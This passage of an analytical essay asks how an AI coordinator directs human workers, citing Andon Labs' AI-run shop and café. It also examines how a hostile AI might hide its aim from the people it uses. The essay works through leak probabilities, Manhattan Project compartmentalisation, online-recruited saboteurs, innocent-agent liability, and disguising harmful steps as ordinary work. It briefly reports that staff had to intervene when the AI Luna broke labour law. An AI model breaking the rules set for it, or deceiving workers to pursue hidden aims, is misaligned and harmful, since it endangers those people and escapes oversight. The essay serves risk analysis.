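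Mona's ordering seems to have improved with a different model. In the first months, when Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, according to ynet. After Andon Labs switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Mona focused more on money and cut back the excessive orders. This wasn't a controlled test, and Mona may also have had more records by then, but the change suggests that some of these failures come from particular models rather than from AI managers in general.

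The shop was still losing money after five months. It had a little over $60,000 left, and its revenue of about $20,000 roughly equalled what Andon Labs had paid for the AI, etailment reports. Much of the AI spending went on running the shop rather than directing its staff, so it can't be used to price a thousand copies, but it does show that an AI coordinator can cost a noticeable amount even with a tiny workforce.

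An AI coordinator can also add waiting time that a human would not. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026) reports that Mona wakes roughly every 30 minutes, deals with its messages and tasks, and then becomes inactive again. A question that arrives at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average. If the answer leads to a second question and then a third, each of those waits almost another half-hour, so the whole exchange takes about an hour and a quarter. A thousand inspectors could all get their answers in the same cycle, so Mona might have high throughput but still reply more slowly than a manager with a telephone. Andon Labs could shorten the cycle, but it would probably have to pay for more computation.

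At the shop, Luna itself slowed down a sale. A reporter from the news site SFGate, whom Slashdot quotes, wanted to buy a can of soda but was not allowed to pay the clerk standing there. The reporter had to order from Luna by telephone, and Luna misheard the brand name, Olipop, as "lollipop". The clerk could have completed the sale sooner. An AI that wants to save time should let inspectors settle ordinary questions themselves rather than require a call for each one, even if a copy of the AI is always free to answer.

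People at Andon Labs also did some of the managing. Software checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts staff if Luna breaks a rule. etailment reports that the company had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law. With two workers, a few people can watch everything the AI does. With 1,000, the company must either add many more people to watch, which brings back the human queue, or leave most of the AI's decisions unchecked.

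Some of the problems are simple to fix. Luna forgot its attendance policy, but an ordinary program could compare every inspector's arrival time with the schedule and alert the AI within a minute if someone was late. The AI could then call the inspector and, if nobody answered, send a second one. That would shorten the wait for the last report.

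## What secrecy costs a plan that uses many people

The pump plan doesn't need to be secret, so every inspector can know that the reports are for a permit and the permit is for repairs. An AI with a hostile aim would have to hide that aim from many of the people it used, which would slow it down.

For example, an inspector who knew that the form was part of a permit application might notice on the first morning that a measurement was missing. If no inspector knows what the form is for, the incomplete form is more likely to reach the permit office and delay the plan by a month.

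But people who know more can also refuse to continue, or report the plan. Secrecy conflicts most with reciprocal work, where everyone adjusts to everyone else, because people can't adjust to work they know nothing about. The coordinator then has to answer questions that colleagues would normally settle among themselves. An AI with a copy for every worker could answer them quickly, but only if the workers knew enough to ask.

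### The chance that nobody exposes the plan

Suppose each of *n* people independently exposes the plan with probability *p*, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the pump plan, as if that plan had to stay secret.

| Workers | Length of the plan | Stays secret if *p* is 0.1% | Stays secret if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 242 days | 99% | 90% |
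| 100 | 62 days | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 44 days | 37% | 0.004% |

At 0.1%, going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves 18 days but cuts the chance of staying secret from 90% to 37%.

In the table, the risk per person is the same however long the plan lasts. If the risk instead builds up at one in 100,000 per person per day, the plan stays secret 98% of the time with ten workers, 94% with 100 and 64% with 1,000. The largest group still does worst because any of its 1,000 people could expose the plan during the 42 fixed days, while they wait for the permit. Its total is 44,000 person-days of risk, compared with 6,200 for the group of 100. If the whole plan could be divided among the workers, the total would be 2,000 person-days for a group of any size.

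### Grimes's estimate and its critics

These values of *p* are invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real one, mainly to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would need too many people to keep quiet. In the model, the chance that a conspiracy of *N* people has come to light after *t* years is

1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Here *p* is the risk per person per year. The expression 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* is the chance that at least one person leaks within a year, and Grimes uses it as the average number of exposures per year.

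Grimes estimated *p* from three scandals: the internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. This gives a *p* of about 4 in a million for the NSA and Tuskegee cases and 245 in a million for the FBI case.

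Using the lowest figure, he calculated that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, and about 250 could keep it for 50 years. With the FBI figure, the five-year limit falls to 42 people.

Both estimates imply little risk of exposure over 44 days, but they are too weak to show that short plans are safe from leaks. If 1,000 people all knew the secret, the risk would be 0.05% with the lowest estimate and 2.6% with the highest. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are far too few and that the numbers of people involved are guesses. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff, although perhaps only hundreds knew about the programme. If 300 did, the estimate of *p* would be 100 times higher.

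Grimes deliberately overcounted, to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. But his sample may bias the estimate the other way, making secrets look harder to keep than they are, because all three secrets came out and nobody can include a conspiracy that is still hidden. Grimes acknowledges this bias but thinks his other assumptions outweigh it.

The cases also fit the model badly. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's methods, had complained about them to his superiors for years, so he doesn't really count as a conspirator. Whether a plan stays secret may depend more on how many people are in a position to notice it than on how many take part.

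Robbins also found a mathematical error. In some of the curves, the chance that a secret had come out fell as conspirators died, as if people could forget what they had learned. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the formula for groups that change in size, and the results for constant groups stayed the same. The formula still has another oddity, because it caps the average number of exposures at one a year. With the lowest *p*, it gives a million people a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year, while multiplying their separate chances gives less than 2%.

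The model's most important feature for a hostile AI is that it counts only people who know the secret, so a thousand workers who know nothing would not count. Those workers might still become suspicious, and outsiders might investigate, but the model leaves out discovery by outsiders.

### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, kept its purpose secret from most of its workers. According to the Nuclear Museum, they learned only what they needed for their own jobs, and only General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, knew about all of it.

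J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bombs, wanted more openness within it. The US Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a weekly colloquium where scientists discussed each other's work. Groves complained that they talked too much about the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still restricted discussion of production schedules and of engineering at other sites, although Los Alamos needed this information.

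In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls a group of technicians who ran punched-card machines to simulate the bomb's explosion. Because of secrecy, nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the purpose, they finished nine in the next three months. They worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. They also realised that a mistake on one card at first affected only the cards next to it, so they didn't have to repeat the whole calculation.

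The explanation probably deserves only part of the credit for this ninefold gain. Feynman had just replaced a manager who had stopped supervising, and the group had started to run two or three problems at once, which let it finish more problems each month without shortening the time each one took. When a colleague needed one urgent result within about a month, Feynman first said it was impossible, because each problem took much longer than the monthly output suggested. The Los Alamos National Laboratory also credits the mathematician Naomi Livesay with programming the machines and leading their operators. Templeton, writing for the laboratory, says the time per calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, a more than fourfold gain.

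Ignorance was dangerous at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Army had worked out that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb, but it didn't know that a much smaller amount, dissolved in water, could start a deadly reaction. The workers didn't know what they were making, so they had no reason to ask whether it was safe. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, discovered the danger only because he had insisted on visiting to find out why the plant's measurements kept coming out wrong.

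Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain how to make the plant safe. An officer wanted him to give the staff rules without explaining the physics, but Feynman thought nobody could follow the rules without understanding them. A colonel agreed after five minutes, and the engineers began to redesign the plant.

Openness carried risks too. Two Los Alamos scientists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, spied for the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. In the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork*, the veteran Ben Diven guesses that hundreds of people could attend the colloquium. If 500 people knew the purpose for two years, the chance of even one leak under Grimes's model is 0.4% with his lowest estimate and 21% with his highest. One laboratory is a small sample, but two spies suggest that the lowest estimate is much too low for a secret that a rival government badly wants.

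Neither spy stopped the project, because the Soviet Union also kept the secret. The effect of a leak depends on who receives the information, whereas Grimes assumes that any leak ends a plan.

The Manhattan Project had military police, security clearances and censors who read the mail. Even so, night patrols at Los Alamos collected about 30 unsecured documents a week, according to the Department of Energy. An AI without a government behind it would have none of these controls.

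### Saboteurs recruited online

More recent evidence comes from people Russia has recruited, often online, for sabotage in Europe since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russian intelligence officers direct this campaign, so it is evidence about using strangers for secret work rather than about AI. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents and 172 identified perpetrators, about 95% of whom had no formal link to Russian intelligence.

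DW reported an earlier version of the count, in which the perpetrators carried out 89 of 110 planned acts and the authorities foiled 21. The true number of foiled plots is probably higher, since intelligence services don't announce them all.

The work was often poor. *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure*, from the London research institute IISS, concludes that Russia achieved reach and volume, but that poor training and equipment made its recruits likely to be detected and to fail. Grossfeld (2025), in *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own*, gives examples. In Paris, the authorities caught people while they were painting Stars of David on buildings, and the Russian connection soon came out. Lithuania detained two Spaniards before they reached the factories they planned to burn.

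Russia can tolerate such failures because the acts mostly don't depend on each other, so an arrest in one country need not stop an attack in another. In RUSI's *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), the security researcher Kinga Redlowska adds that even failed attacks spread fear and use up police resources. But a single failure can ruin a plan that needs every step to work. If each of ten steps succeeded 81% of the time, the rate at which the 110 acts went ahead, all ten would succeed only 12% of the time.

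These figures have the same sampling problem as Grimes's. Riehle (2026) argues in *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* that the attention to low-level agents obscures agents nobody has identified, who may be moving on to harder tasks. Even the known agents were often used more than once. Schuurman (2026) found in *Russia’s low-level agents* that more than a third of 145 agents had taken part in several operations.

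Exposure can also come too late to delay a plan, though an arrest six months after the plan has finished may still punish someone. Many cases become public only when an investigation ends. Of the 41 incidents the ICCT added in its latest count, 29 happened before its monitoring resumed in mid-2025.

### Who is responsible when a worker doesn't know

Workers' legal position also depends on what they know. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies mainly English criminal law to AI agents that hire people. Under the innocent-agent principle, someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime is not guilty, and the law treats the person who arranged it as the perpetrator. In one old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife.

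When an AI organises a crime, there may be nobody to convict. Krook imagines an agent that organises a crime to achieve a lawful goal set by its user. Neither the user nor the developer intended the crime, the workers may not have known about it, and the law does not recognise the AI as a person who could be guilty. A user who did intend the crime is liable in the ordinary way, and a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking may also be liable.

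Krook proposes to close the gap with strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for users and workers who ignore commonly known risks. Developers would face it for public harm and systemic risks. If such a law passed, workers would have more reason to ask what a job was for before accepting it. Their questions would slow down a hostile plan, but an honest one like the pump repairs would face them too.

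### Work that looks ordinary

Many steps in a harmful plan may be legal and look ordinary, which weakens the argument that secrecy adds much time and risk. That argument assumes that workers would object if they understood what they were doing, but Krook points out that a person who sees only one step may have no way to recognise the crime. Couriers rarely know what a parcel is for, even when the sender has nothing to hide. For work like this, secrecy may add almost no coordination time, and the risk of exposure per person may be far below 0.1%.

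An AI might also need to tell fewer people about its plan than a human organiser would. Los Alamos had to tell its scientists the project's purpose because they made the parts of the design fit together. If copies of an AI could do that work, perhaps no human would need to know the whole plan, and the three scandals Grimes studied would be a poor guide to how long the plan would stay secret.

Hiding the aim from the people doing the work is practical only for tasks that the AI can specify correctly in advance. In the flash organizations, most changes to the plan came from people below the leaders. People who don't know the aim can't suggest changes like these, so the AI would have to find more of its mistakes itself, often after the work had failed.

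Making a step look ordinary helps less when it needs somebody's consent. A mechanic can replace a valve without knowing who wants the village to have water, but a permit office usually asks what a project is for, and an evasive answer could delay the permit.
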